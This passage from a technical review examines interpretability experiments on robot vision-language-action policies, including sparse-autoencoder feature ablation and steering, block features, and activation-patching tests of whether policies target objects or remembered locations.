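OpenVLA provides the best evidence for ranking features by events. Silencing the features ranked highest this way lowered success by 19.2 points on average, and the top three accounted for nearly all of the drop. Silencing the features with the highest average strength lowered success much less. Silencing a feature removes zᵢdᵢ, so stronger features generally get larger edits, but the two rankings shared only 5% of their top features. Average strength therefore doesn't explain why silencing the event-ranked features lowered success more.

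In the action expert, by contrast, removing almost any high-ranking feature made the policy fail, whichever ranking the feature came from. In some failures, the arm swung unstably until time ran out. Jin and colleagues interpret this as broad sensitivity, not as evidence that the features control particular events. Removing a strong feature for a whole rollout probably also puts the network in a state that never occurred in training.

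Results from shorter edits support this interpretation. On 12 tasks, Jin and colleagues chose starting states from which the unedited policy succeeded. Silencing one event-ranked feature throughout the rollout reduced success to 16.7%. Success was 71.1% when they silenced it only during the 30 steps before the task would normally finish, and 83.9% with a 10-step window. Much of the damage therefore came from silencing the feature for so long.

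#### Are the features specific to one task?

The feature that scores highest for an event, such as grasping a particular carton, seems to contribute to skills that many tasks share, like reaching or grasping. Naming it after that event would therefore be misleading. Jin and colleagues took the highest-scoring feature for each of 30 events and suppressed it both in the event's own task and in a different one. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 points in the original task and 17.3 in the other. In the action expert, where they used a milder edit, it fell by 24.0 and 26.9 points.

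#### Are the features better than other directions?

An SAE is useful for perturbation only if perturbing its directions reveals more than perturbing arbitrary ones. Jin and colleagues compared edits of equal size at layer 17 of the action expert, using α = 0.6 for the SAE feature. The policy succeeded 99.0% of the time without an edit.

| Direction edited | Success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
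| SAE feature | 77.0% | 74.0–80.0% |
| Direction of large variation (principal component) | 79.5% | 78.5–80.0% |
| One of the layer's own numbers | 83.0% | 81.0–84.5% |
| Random direction | 89.0% | 86.0–91.5% |

The SAE feature had the largest effect, but a principal component, which is much easier to compute, did nearly as well. None of the edits clearly affected OpenVLA at this strength, so the comparison can't show whether the features behind its 19.2-point fall were better than other directions.

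The dictionary also depends on the random seed. When Jin and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds, any two shared at most two of their top five features. Silencing the top features still sharply reduced success with each of three action-expert SAEs, so the overall result is reliable even though the individual features change with the seed. TopK acts on each feature separately, which stops the dictionary from rotating as freely as a task code can, but different training runs can still learn different features.

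### Changing the strength and measuring the lift

Reducing α in the action expert from 1 to 0 lowered the success rate from normal to almost zero, with most of the drop in a narrow range of α. The success rate can change this abruptly even if the robot's movement changes gradually.

Jin and colleagues therefore measured how high the robot lifted a bowl before putting it down. At layer 5 of the action expert, they scaled six features on each of two tasks, three from the rankings and three chosen at random. One feature in each task consistently raised the lift:

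| Task group | How the feature was chosen | Change in lift at α = 1.5 | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | At random | +6.1 cm | 30 of 30 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | From a ranking | +7.2 cm | 20 of 20 |

Success rate alone would have missed both effects completely. The robot still completed the task, but it moved differently.

The size of the effect is less certain, because Jin and colleagues highlighted these two features after seeing the results for all six on each task. They later tested another event-ranked feature, from a different SAE, on 30 new starting states. At α = 1.5 it raised the bowl by only 0.9 cm (confidence interval 0.4 to 1.5 cm). A stronger edit, at α = 2, raised it by 0.6 cm. In a task with a milk carton, amplifying an event-ranked feature raised the carton no more than amplifying a random feature did.

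A feature that reliably changes the lift may not be a "lift feature". When Jin and colleagues gave the policy an unrelated instruction, amplifying the feature from the follow-up test did not make the policy lift the bowl higher. The feature could adjust a lift that was already part of the task, but they found no sign that it could start one. One of the two large effects also came from a randomly chosen feature, so the event ranking may not be a good way to find features that control height.

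In OpenVLA, measuring the gripper's path also revealed effects that recording only task success would have missed. When both the edited and unedited runs succeeded, silencing an event-ranked feature moved the path by 4.5 cm on average, compared with 1.8 cm for a random feature.

### A test on a real robot

Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 to move a real robot arm towards either red or yellow chips, depending on the instruction. They swapped the positions of the chips between trials so that the arm couldn't succeed by repeating one movement. Because strong edits had made simulated arms unstable, they limited the range of α for safety.

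The clearest effect was at layer 17 of the action expert. The more Jin and colleagues suppressed the selected feature, the farther the gripper stayed from the chips named in the instruction. Results at earlier layers were noisier. The experiment shows that a single feature can affect how well a real robot follows an instruction. It doesn't show that the feature represents colour, since a feature that helped the arm reach any object would have the same effect. The researchers did not reliably control which colour the arm approached.

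They tried Häon and colleagues' method on the same robot, using directions associated with words for red and yellow. Over ten rollouts per condition, the results overlapped with those for random directions, while changing the instruction worked much better. Speed and height may be easier to steer this way than the choice of a target.

Jin and colleagues say that choosing the right feature and strength for a desired change is still an open problem. They also found no reliable meaning for individual features. They used a vision-language model to label the events, but a label for an event doesn't show what a feature does during it.

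### Naming a feature before testing it

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, named features more carefully. They began with a fixed list of concepts, including states such as "the bowl is grasped" and decisions such as "the arm will go down next". They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true almost every time the feature was strongly active, and the feature was active in a large enough share of the cases where the concept was true. The name then had to pass the same test on new episodes.

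For decisions, they also checked whether the feature affected the robot. They held one feature at a large fixed value throughout a rollout and counted the steps on which the arm moved in the named direction. In OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 movement concepts. The share of steps in the named direction rose from 0–0.25 to 0.92–1.00, while random features of equal size did not steer the arm.

These results are much clearer than those for the bowl, partly because the measurement matches the feature's name. If a feature supposedly means "down", the experimenter can check whether the arm moves down. The edit is also very strong, since it holds the feature at a high value on every step. It shows that the feature can push the arm down, but not how much the policy normally relies on it. Silencing the feature when the policy would normally move the arm down would test that.

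Ahmed and colleagues also disagree with Swann and colleagues, who concluded that most SAE features in VLAs are memorised, meaning they respond to only a few episodes or scenes. Swann and colleagues classed at most a tenth of features as general, and fewer than one in 200 in OpenVLA. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this low share to averaging all of a frame's tokens before training the SAE. They trained on each token separately and found many features whose names still fit in new episodes. Finding few meaningful features may therefore indicate a problem with the SAE rather than the policy.

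### Why many single edits have no effect

Most of the tests so far concern two policies. Grant and colleagues silenced single features in five VLAs, using the same formula with α = 0. They selected features that were more active in tasks involving a concept, such as opening something or handling a bowl, and then measured success on individual tasks. Across about 15,000 combinations of concept and task, the share with no effect ranged from 28% to 92%:

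| Policy | Normal success on LIBERO | Combinations with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 92% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 82% |
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 54% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 59% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 28% |

Grant and colleagues suggest that the reason is redundancy. If several features carry the same concept, the policy can lose one and still use the others, as in the earlier example where either of two features was enough. This is plausible, particularly since different SAE runs can split the same information among different numbers of features.

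But silencing one feature at a time can't confirm that explanation. A feature may also have no effect because later layers don't use it. Grant and colleagues found a hint of this in π0.5. On one group of tasks, silencing a feature chosen for its association with a concept left success at 93%, while silencing one chosen for its association with the arm's movements lowered success by 14 percentage points. The first feature may have indicated the concept well but had little control over the arm. A third possibility is that the edit changed the path but not the outcome, as happened in Jin and colleagues' experiments.

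Chance may explain some of the differences between policies. If "no effect" means that the number of successes stayed exactly the same, and each condition had five independent rollouts, an edit that did nothing would leave the number unchanged about 64% of the time for a policy with a 95% success rate, but only 26% for one with a 67% success rate. The order in the table roughly follows this pattern. Chance can't be the whole explanation, because every combination had an effect in the SmolVLA task group with the highest normal success. Still, the 28% figure is weak evidence that SmolVLA's features are less redundant than the others'.

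Large effects are less likely to come from chance. In most layers of the action-generating parts of π0.5 and GR00T, at least 40% of the combinations lowered success by 50 points or more. In the other three policies, the share was below 10% in nearly every layer. How much a policy depends on a single feature can therefore vary greatly with its design.

Testing for redundancy requires silencing several features together. Jin and colleagues did this in PaliGemma, where single edits had had little effect. At layer 0, silencing one random feature lowered success by 0.7 points on average. Silencing 16 at once lowered it by about 46 points on average, and by 90 points in the worst task group. At layer 16, even the joint edit had almost no effect, probably because the action expert reads from all of PaliGemma's layers and a late edit reaches few of them.

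The layer 0 result shows how much single edits can miss. It doesn't prove that the 16 features were substitutes for one another, because removing all 16 also changes the layer more than removing one, and 16 unrelated losses could add up to a failure. A better test would compare the joint edit with an equally large edit in other directions.

### Features with several dimensions

Some quantities, like the goals on a circle described earlier, can only be represented by several numbers that change together. An ordinary SAE feature has only one direction, so the SAE tends to represent a curve with several features, each covering a short section. Scaling one of these features changes the size of its contribution but doesn't move the policy's state along the curve.

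*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) uses *block features* instead. Each feature has three numbers, which switch on or off together, and its contribution to the layer is

z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃.

The length of (z₁, z₂, z₃) indicates how strongly the feature is present, and its position indicates which value it represents. In one example from the VLA MolmoAct2, one block tracks both how far the gripper is open and which side of the gripper is in view. The ordinary SAE used a separate feature for each side.

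As with a task code, rotating the three numbers and adjusting the directions to match changes nothing. Varying z₁ alone would therefore have no special meaning, so it is more natural to perturb the whole block.

#### Redirecting a robot to another object

To compare the two kinds of features, the experimenters told a robot running MolmoAct2 to put one object in a basket and edited the network so that it would choose another. They made the edit at an early layer, on the token for the object's name. In place of scaling the selected features, they gave them the values that the network produces when the instruction names the other object:

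h′ = h + (contribution with the new values) − (contribution with the old values).

This resembles copying z₁ and z₃ from Bottom's code into Top's in the four-goal example.

An automatic search added features to a set in order of how much they differed between the two instructions, until the set produced at least 75% of the effect of replacing the token's whole vector. It then removed any unnecessary features. The experimenters fixed the sets before testing them on new scenes, with three pairs of objects, two directions per pair and ten trials per direction.

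| | Block features | Ordinary SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Features changed, on average | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Numbers changed, on average | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| Reached for the new object | 100% | 88.3% |
| Grasped it | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| Put it in the basket | 93.3% | 75.0% |

The robot completed the task in 56 of 60 trials with block features and 45 of 60 with ordinary features. Four of the 11 extra failures with ordinary features came from redirecting the robot from a towel to a computer mouse and seven from the other directions, so the advantage of block features wasn't limited to one case. But there were only six feature sets of each kind, so the 60 trials are less informative than 60 independent tests.

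The block edits were also not simpler in every sense, because each block contains three numbers. Changing 2.3 blocks therefore changes about seven numbers, almost three times as many as the ordinary edits. The blocks may have worked better partly because they could transfer more of the other object's representation. They do help an experimenter find numbers that belong together without testing every combination.

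A single block was enough in only one of the six directions, and every ordinary set had at least two features. The search kept only the features needed to stay above the 75% threshold, so changing them one at a time would probably have had weaker effects, and an experimenter might have dismissed some of them as unimportant.

Single features did much better near the end of the network. In a separate test, the experimenters compared the first movement predicted after each edit with the one predicted after replacing all of the layer's activity. At a late layer that represents where the arm should go, one ordinary feature reproduced 98.2% of the effect and one block reproduced 99.7%. At a middle layer, where the edit had to change where the robot saw each object, the search needed about 36 ordinary features or 20 blocks. The ordinary features transferred better to new cases, at 97.3% compared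 with 84.6% for the blocks. Whether varying one number is enough depends heavily on where in the policy that number is.

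## Evidence from replacing all of a layer's activity at once

When Jin and colleagues suppressed a feature on a real robot, the gripper stayed farther from the chips named in the instruction, but they couldn't tell what the feature represented. Grant and colleagues argue that this problem is general. While the task stays the same, steering one feature can't show whether it represents an object or the place where that object sat during training, because the two vary together in every learned feature.

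Suppose a cup stood on the left of the table in every training demonstration. One policy might learn to find the cup in the camera image and reach for it, while another might learn to go left whenever the instruction mentions the cup. Each could have a feature that becomes active when the instruction mentions the cup. Silencing that feature would stop both policies from reaching for the cup, and strengthening it would draw both arms to the left, where the cup is, so no choice of strength would distinguish the two policies.

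Moving the cup to the right would distinguish the two explanations. They are hard to tell apart because the scene stays the same, so editing a single feature in a rearranged scene could in principle be enough. But many single-feature edits have no visible effect, and if the arm carries on as before, the result supports neither explanation. Grant and colleagues therefore replaced all of a layer's activity and changed the scene at the same time.

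### The replacement procedure

Their method extends *activation patching*, which copies activity from one run of a network into another, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese channels. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that testing each layer and position takes another pass through the network.

For a robot, the copying has to continue throughout the rollout:

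1. Run the policy on task A, in scene A and with A's instruction, and keep a successful rollout.
2. Record the activity of the chosen layers at every step.
3. Start task B, in a different scene and with B's instruction.
4. At each step of B, overwrite the chosen layers with the activity from the same step of A, and let the rest of the network compute the action. If B outlasts the recording, stop overwriting when the recording ends.
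5. Compare the arm's movements with those in ordinary runs of A and B.

In π0.5, Grant and colleagues overwrote the activity in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, which plans 50 movements at a time. Each layer holds 1,024 numbers per movement, so the edit replaces 102,400 numbers in one pass. The rest of the network still receives B's image and instruction.

If the copied activity encodes "pick up the cup", the arm should reach for a cup in scene B. If it encodes "move to these coordinates", the arm should go to where the cup stood in scene A, even if nothing is there.

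### The override rate

To score the runs, Grant and colleagues used the cosine between two actions, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. At each step they computed

Δ = cos(edited action, A's action) − cos(edited action, B's action).

If the cosines are 0.9 and 0.3, Δ is 0.6 and the edited run clearly resembles A. If they are 0.82 and 0.80, Δ is only 0.02, and they call any difference of 0.05 or less a tie. The *override rate* leaves ties out:

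override rate = P(Δ > 0.05, given that |Δ| > 0.05).

A second version includes every case and counts any Δ above zero as an override. The formulas apply to single steps, but the published results are counts of episodes.

Leaving out ties can make a large difference. If 60 of 100 episodes are ties and the other 40 all resemble A, the override rate is 100%, although only 40 episodes clearly followed A. This is close to what happened with X-VLA:

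| Policy | Episodes | Override rate, ties left out | Ties included | Task B completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7%* | 0.0% |

*From 180 episodes, scored by the gripper's velocity instead of the policy's actions. On that measure, X-VLA's rate with ties included is 52.8%.

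The result for π0.5 hardly depends on the scoring, because only 0.3% of its cases were ties. GR00T's result does depend on it, falling from 57.0% to 6.7%. Ties made up only 5.6% of GR00T's cases, too few to explain the drop. Most of the drop probably comes from the switch to gripper velocity, which means GR00T's arm rarely moved as it had in task A. The 57.0% is an average of very different results for three groups of tasks: 85.6%, 52.2% and 33.3%.

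SmolVLA's 52.1% is also an average of two experiments. The rate was 78.6% when Grant and colleagues replaced activity in the action expert and 25.6% when they replaced it in the vision-language part. The figure to compare with π0.5 is therefore 78.6%. Grant and colleagues attribute the lower rate to SmolVLA's design, in which layers of the two parts alternate. But their edit to SmolVLA was also weaker because, for technical reasons, they replaced only what one component of each layer adds and left the rest of the live activity unchanged.

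#### Random directions and shuffled steps

Grant and colleagues tested whether any large disturbance, regardless of its content, would push the policy into a familiar movement. They gave π0.5 random directions of the same size at the same layers. The actions were then closer to A's in 50% of 50 episodes, and in 45.5% of 200 episodes in a repeat. Both are about chance level, so the content of the copied activity matters.

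However, a high override rate doesn't show that the arm carried out task A. When Grant and colleagues shuffled the recorded steps into a random order, π0.5 still had an override rate of 87.0% in 54 episodes, compared with 100% in the original order. An arm that makes A's movements in the wrong order would be unlikely to complete the task.

Grant and colleagues also compared the shapes of whole paths, allowing for differences in speed. By this measure, the edited path was closer to A's in 90.7% of episodes on one group of tasks and 86.4% on another, but only 45.8% on a group of long tasks. They attribute the last figure to edited runs that ended early, though it comes from only 24 episodes.

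### The test on a real robot

Grant and colleagues then trained π0.5 further on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks with a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. Without any edits, the model succeeded in 160 of 210 trials. For the replacement test, they used two of these tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a gray block on a blue one. The table shows how often the arm performed the recorded task instead of the one in its instruction.

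| Edit | Blocks recorded, toy instruction | Toy recorded, blocks instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activity | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| None | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random direction of equal size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight exceptions, the arm first reached for the toy but failed to grip it.

Next, they moved the recorded task's object 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's original place, where it closed its gripper on empty air or, if another block was there, picked up that block instead. When the two blocks had swapped places, it stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. When given the recorded task's instruction without the replacement, the policy reached for the object in its new place.

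Grant and colleagues conclude that the copied activity is a motor program tied to coordinates, and that this explains why VLAs often fail when objects move. The first claim fits the results well, but the second doesn't follow from them, because of where in the network the researchers made the edit.

### Copying the last layer replays the recording

π0.5 generates movements by *flow matching*. It starts from random numbers, ε, and adds a series of corrections that the action expert computes. The expert's 18 layers are numbered 0 to 17, so layer 17 is the last one before the corrections come out. Overwriting it at all 50 positions produces A's corrections, whatever the camera shows. In the recording, those corrections turned ε_A into the action a_A, so they add up to a_A − ε_A. The edited run therefore produces

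a = ε_B + (a_A − ε_A).

Grant and colleagues gave the same formula and checked it in simulation. When they reused A's random numbers, so that ε_B = ε_A, the edited action matched the recorded one exactly. With fresh random numbers, it was off by 2.18 in one draw and 3.73 in another, compared with a recorded action of size 1.03. They therefore reused A's random numbers on the real robot.

So the edited policy sent the robot the same commands as in the recording. A program that played those commands back would also have driven the arm to the recorded place 50 times out of 50, whether π0.5 had originally found the object by looking for it or by remembering a location. The moved-object test therefore can't distinguish a "cup" policy from a "go left" policy. The unedited runs are more informative, and in those the arm reached for the object where it actually was.

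Playback also accounts for two other results. Training π0.5 on a tenth of the data left the override at 54 of 54 episodes, as it should if the edit simply copies movements. In another test, Grant and colleagues mixed a share α of A's activity with the live activity at both layers. If layer 17 mostly passes on what it receives from layer 16, the recorded share after both edits is

α + (1 − α)α = 1 − (1 − α)².

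Task A's share is 44% at α = 0.25 and 75% at α = 0.5. If the arm follows whichever task has the larger share, it should switch from B to A between those two values. It did, following A in 4 of 35 episodes at α = 0.25 and in 34 of 35 at α = 0.5.

The result can be quite different in the middle of a network. In a preliminary test, *STAGE* (2026) copied layer-16 activity between instructions with different target objects in OpenVLA, which has 32 layers. The edit moved the action towards the one for the other target in only 37 of 100 examples. The average distance from that action rose slightly, from 1.290 to 1.344.

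### Replacing only the activity for the instruction

An edit near the start of the network leaves the policy free to use the current image. Grant and colleagues made one in PaliGemma, the vision-language part of π0.5. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then overwrote the activity at the instruction's positions with the average recorded under the real instruction. They scored success on the task in the missing instruction:

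| Condition | π0.5 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Real instruction | 139 of 150 | 46 of 50 |
| Filler | 12 of 150 | 0 of 50 |
| Filler, with recorded instruction activity | 137 of 150 | 44 of 50 |

In π0.5, adding a single direction at layer 2 produced 113 successes in 150 trials, while a random direction of equal size produced 6. The intervention worked at layers 2 and 5 but not at layers 9 and 13, so the policy seems to process the instruction in its early layers. Adding the difference between real and filler activity also worked in GR00T (93 of 100) and partly in X-VLA (50 of 90). In OpenVLA-OFT, it produced 8 successes in 30 trials, compared with 6 for the filler alone.

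These edits show that the instruction's activity can select a task. They don't show whether that activity selects an object or a place, because Grant and colleagues recorded and tested it in the same scene. Repeating the edit with the objects moved would test the cup question better than overwriting the last layers, because the policy could still respond to their new positions.

### Blending the text activity of two tasks

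*VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (Li, 2025) comes closer to that test with an experiment on π0, an earlier model in the same family. Li ran π0 on 20 demonstrations of each task, recorded the activity at the text positions in every layer, and averaged it over all steps and demonstrations. Adding this average, T, to a run with a blank instruction raised the success rate from 16–28% to 81–94%, depending on the group of tasks. With the real instruction, the success rate was 95–98%.

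Li then combined two tasks. For example, π0 had learned to put cream cheese in a bowl and to put the bowl on a cabinet, but it usually failed to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. Li gave it the new instruction and changed the text activity h during the run:

h′ = h + (1 − α)(T₁ − T₂) + α(T₂ − T₁) = h + (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂).

The share α rises from 0 to 1 over roughly the length of a normal run. At the start, the edit adds the first task's activity and subtracts the second's. Halfway through it does nothing, and at the end it is reversed. Li tested this on 20 such combinations, with ten runs of each:

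| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| New instruction | 9% |
| New instruction and blended activity | 83% |
| Blank instruction and blended activity | 25% |
| First task's instruction, then the second's | 69% |

π0 therefore already had the movements it needed. Most of the gain didn't require any internal edit, because switching between two ordinary instructions halfway through raised success to 69%. In both methods the experimenter supplied the order of the two tasks and the timing of the change, which may be what π0 couldn't work out from the new instruction. The new instruction still mattered, since blending worked poorly without it.

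#### The orange juice and the wine bottle

Four of the combinations put unfamiliar objects in familiar places. In one, π0 had to put orange juice on the stove. Li placed the orange juice where the wine bottle had stood in training and moved the bottle to the cream cheese's old place. Li then supplied text activity and word vectors from a task that involved picking up the wine bottle, and π0 picked up the orange juice. Across the four tasks, this approach succeeded 85% of the time.

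This is stronger evidence about objects and places than the moved-object test on the UR10e. Li changed only the text side of the network, so π0 could still have used the camera image to go to the bottle, which was within reach. For this policy and scene, "wine bottle" worked like "the object in the wine bottle's usual place".

### Moving objects without editing the network

Researchers can also test whether a policy goes to an object or to a place by rearranging the scene without changing the network. Li moved the target objects in a group of LIBERO tasks to places where no target had been in training. π0, π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA all had a success rate of zero. Their grippers went to the target's old location, picked up whatever was there and put it in the basket.

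π0.5 gives a less extreme result. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Guide, Act*, tested it in 8,000 episodes of a modified LIBERO. It succeeded in 92.0% of episodes with a reworded instruction, but in only 22.2% when objects had swapped places and about 25% when the instruction named a new target. In a separate set of 390 episodes with moved objects, it still lifted the correct object 42.3% of the time. If it had only memorised places, it should have done so far less often. When a controller first moved the gripper above the correct object, the figure rose to 93.1%, so most failures came from going to the wrong place, not from an inability to grasp.

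These tests address the cup question more directly than replacing the last layers' activity does, and they are easier to interpret because the network stays in its normal state. But they can't show which part of the network selects the destination, and replacement can help with that. In SmolVLA, for instance, copying activity into the action expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while copying it into the vision-language part tended to make the arm stall.

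### Finding the feature within the layer

Replacing a whole layer's activity can show that the layer is enough to redirect the robot, but not which of its features are responsible. In an earlier draft, Grant and colleagues describe silencing and scaling a feature as special cases of replacement, which suggests that an experimenter can narrow the search by copying A's values for only some features and checking whether the effect remains. The search that found two or three features for redirecting MolmoAct2 worked this way.

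In the last layer of π0.5's action expert, Grant and colleagues replaced only the 20 of 1,024 numbers that best distinguished the tasks. For three of five pairs of tasks, the robot still completed B every time, and for a fourth it did so 67% of the time. Replacing all 1,024 numbers reduced success to zero for four of the five pairs. Replacing the numbers that best identify the task is therefore not enough to redirect the arm from this layer, even though those numbers would make a good probe.

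A partial replacement also creates new combinations of activity, which the network may not handle normally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes how an edit can take effect by switching on a part of the network that is inactive in ordinary runs. According to a result reviewed in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), patching estimates also include interaction effects that grow with the distance between the old and new activity.

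In π0.5, the copied activity was far from normal. Grant and colleagues modelled the normal range of activity on six tasks and copied in activity from four others. At layer 16, only 0.4% of the copied activity fell within the range that covers 95% of normal cases. Including the four source tasks when modelling the normal range raised this to only 9.1%. The random directions were at least as far from normal and didn't reproduce task A, so distance alone can't explain the override. Distance could still distort an estimate of how much each feature contributes.

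### Which policies and benchmarks the tests covered

In all five VLAs, replacing activity nearly always stopped the robot from completing task B. This is weak evidence of redirection, because random directions also reduced π0.5's success, to between 0% and 30%. The evidence that the robot followed task A's movements is clear for π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, though OpenVLA-OFT had more ties. For X-VLA and GR00T, the evidence depends on the scoring, and for SmolVLA, it depends on which part of the network the experimenters edited. The random-direction control, the mixing test and the trials on a real arm all used π0.5. Li's blending results come only from π0. Li also tried the method on π0-FAST, but its decoder often failed to turn the edited output into actions.

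The replacement tests on Meta-World, the benchmark that Kumar and colleagues found too complex for their path plots, used only SmolVLA. The override rate was 12.4%. The arm kept to task B's movements in 89.7% of cases on easy tasks and 73.8% on very hard ones. (The earlier draft's caption mislabels these two figures as override rates.) SmolVLA also barely needed its instruction on easy tasks, where an empty one lowered success only from 85% to 82%. On hard tasks, success fell from 62% to 41%. These runs show that whole-layer replacement is feasible on Meta-World, but SmolVLA uses images and written instructions, so they provide no evidence about the four-number task codes of Kumar and colleagues.
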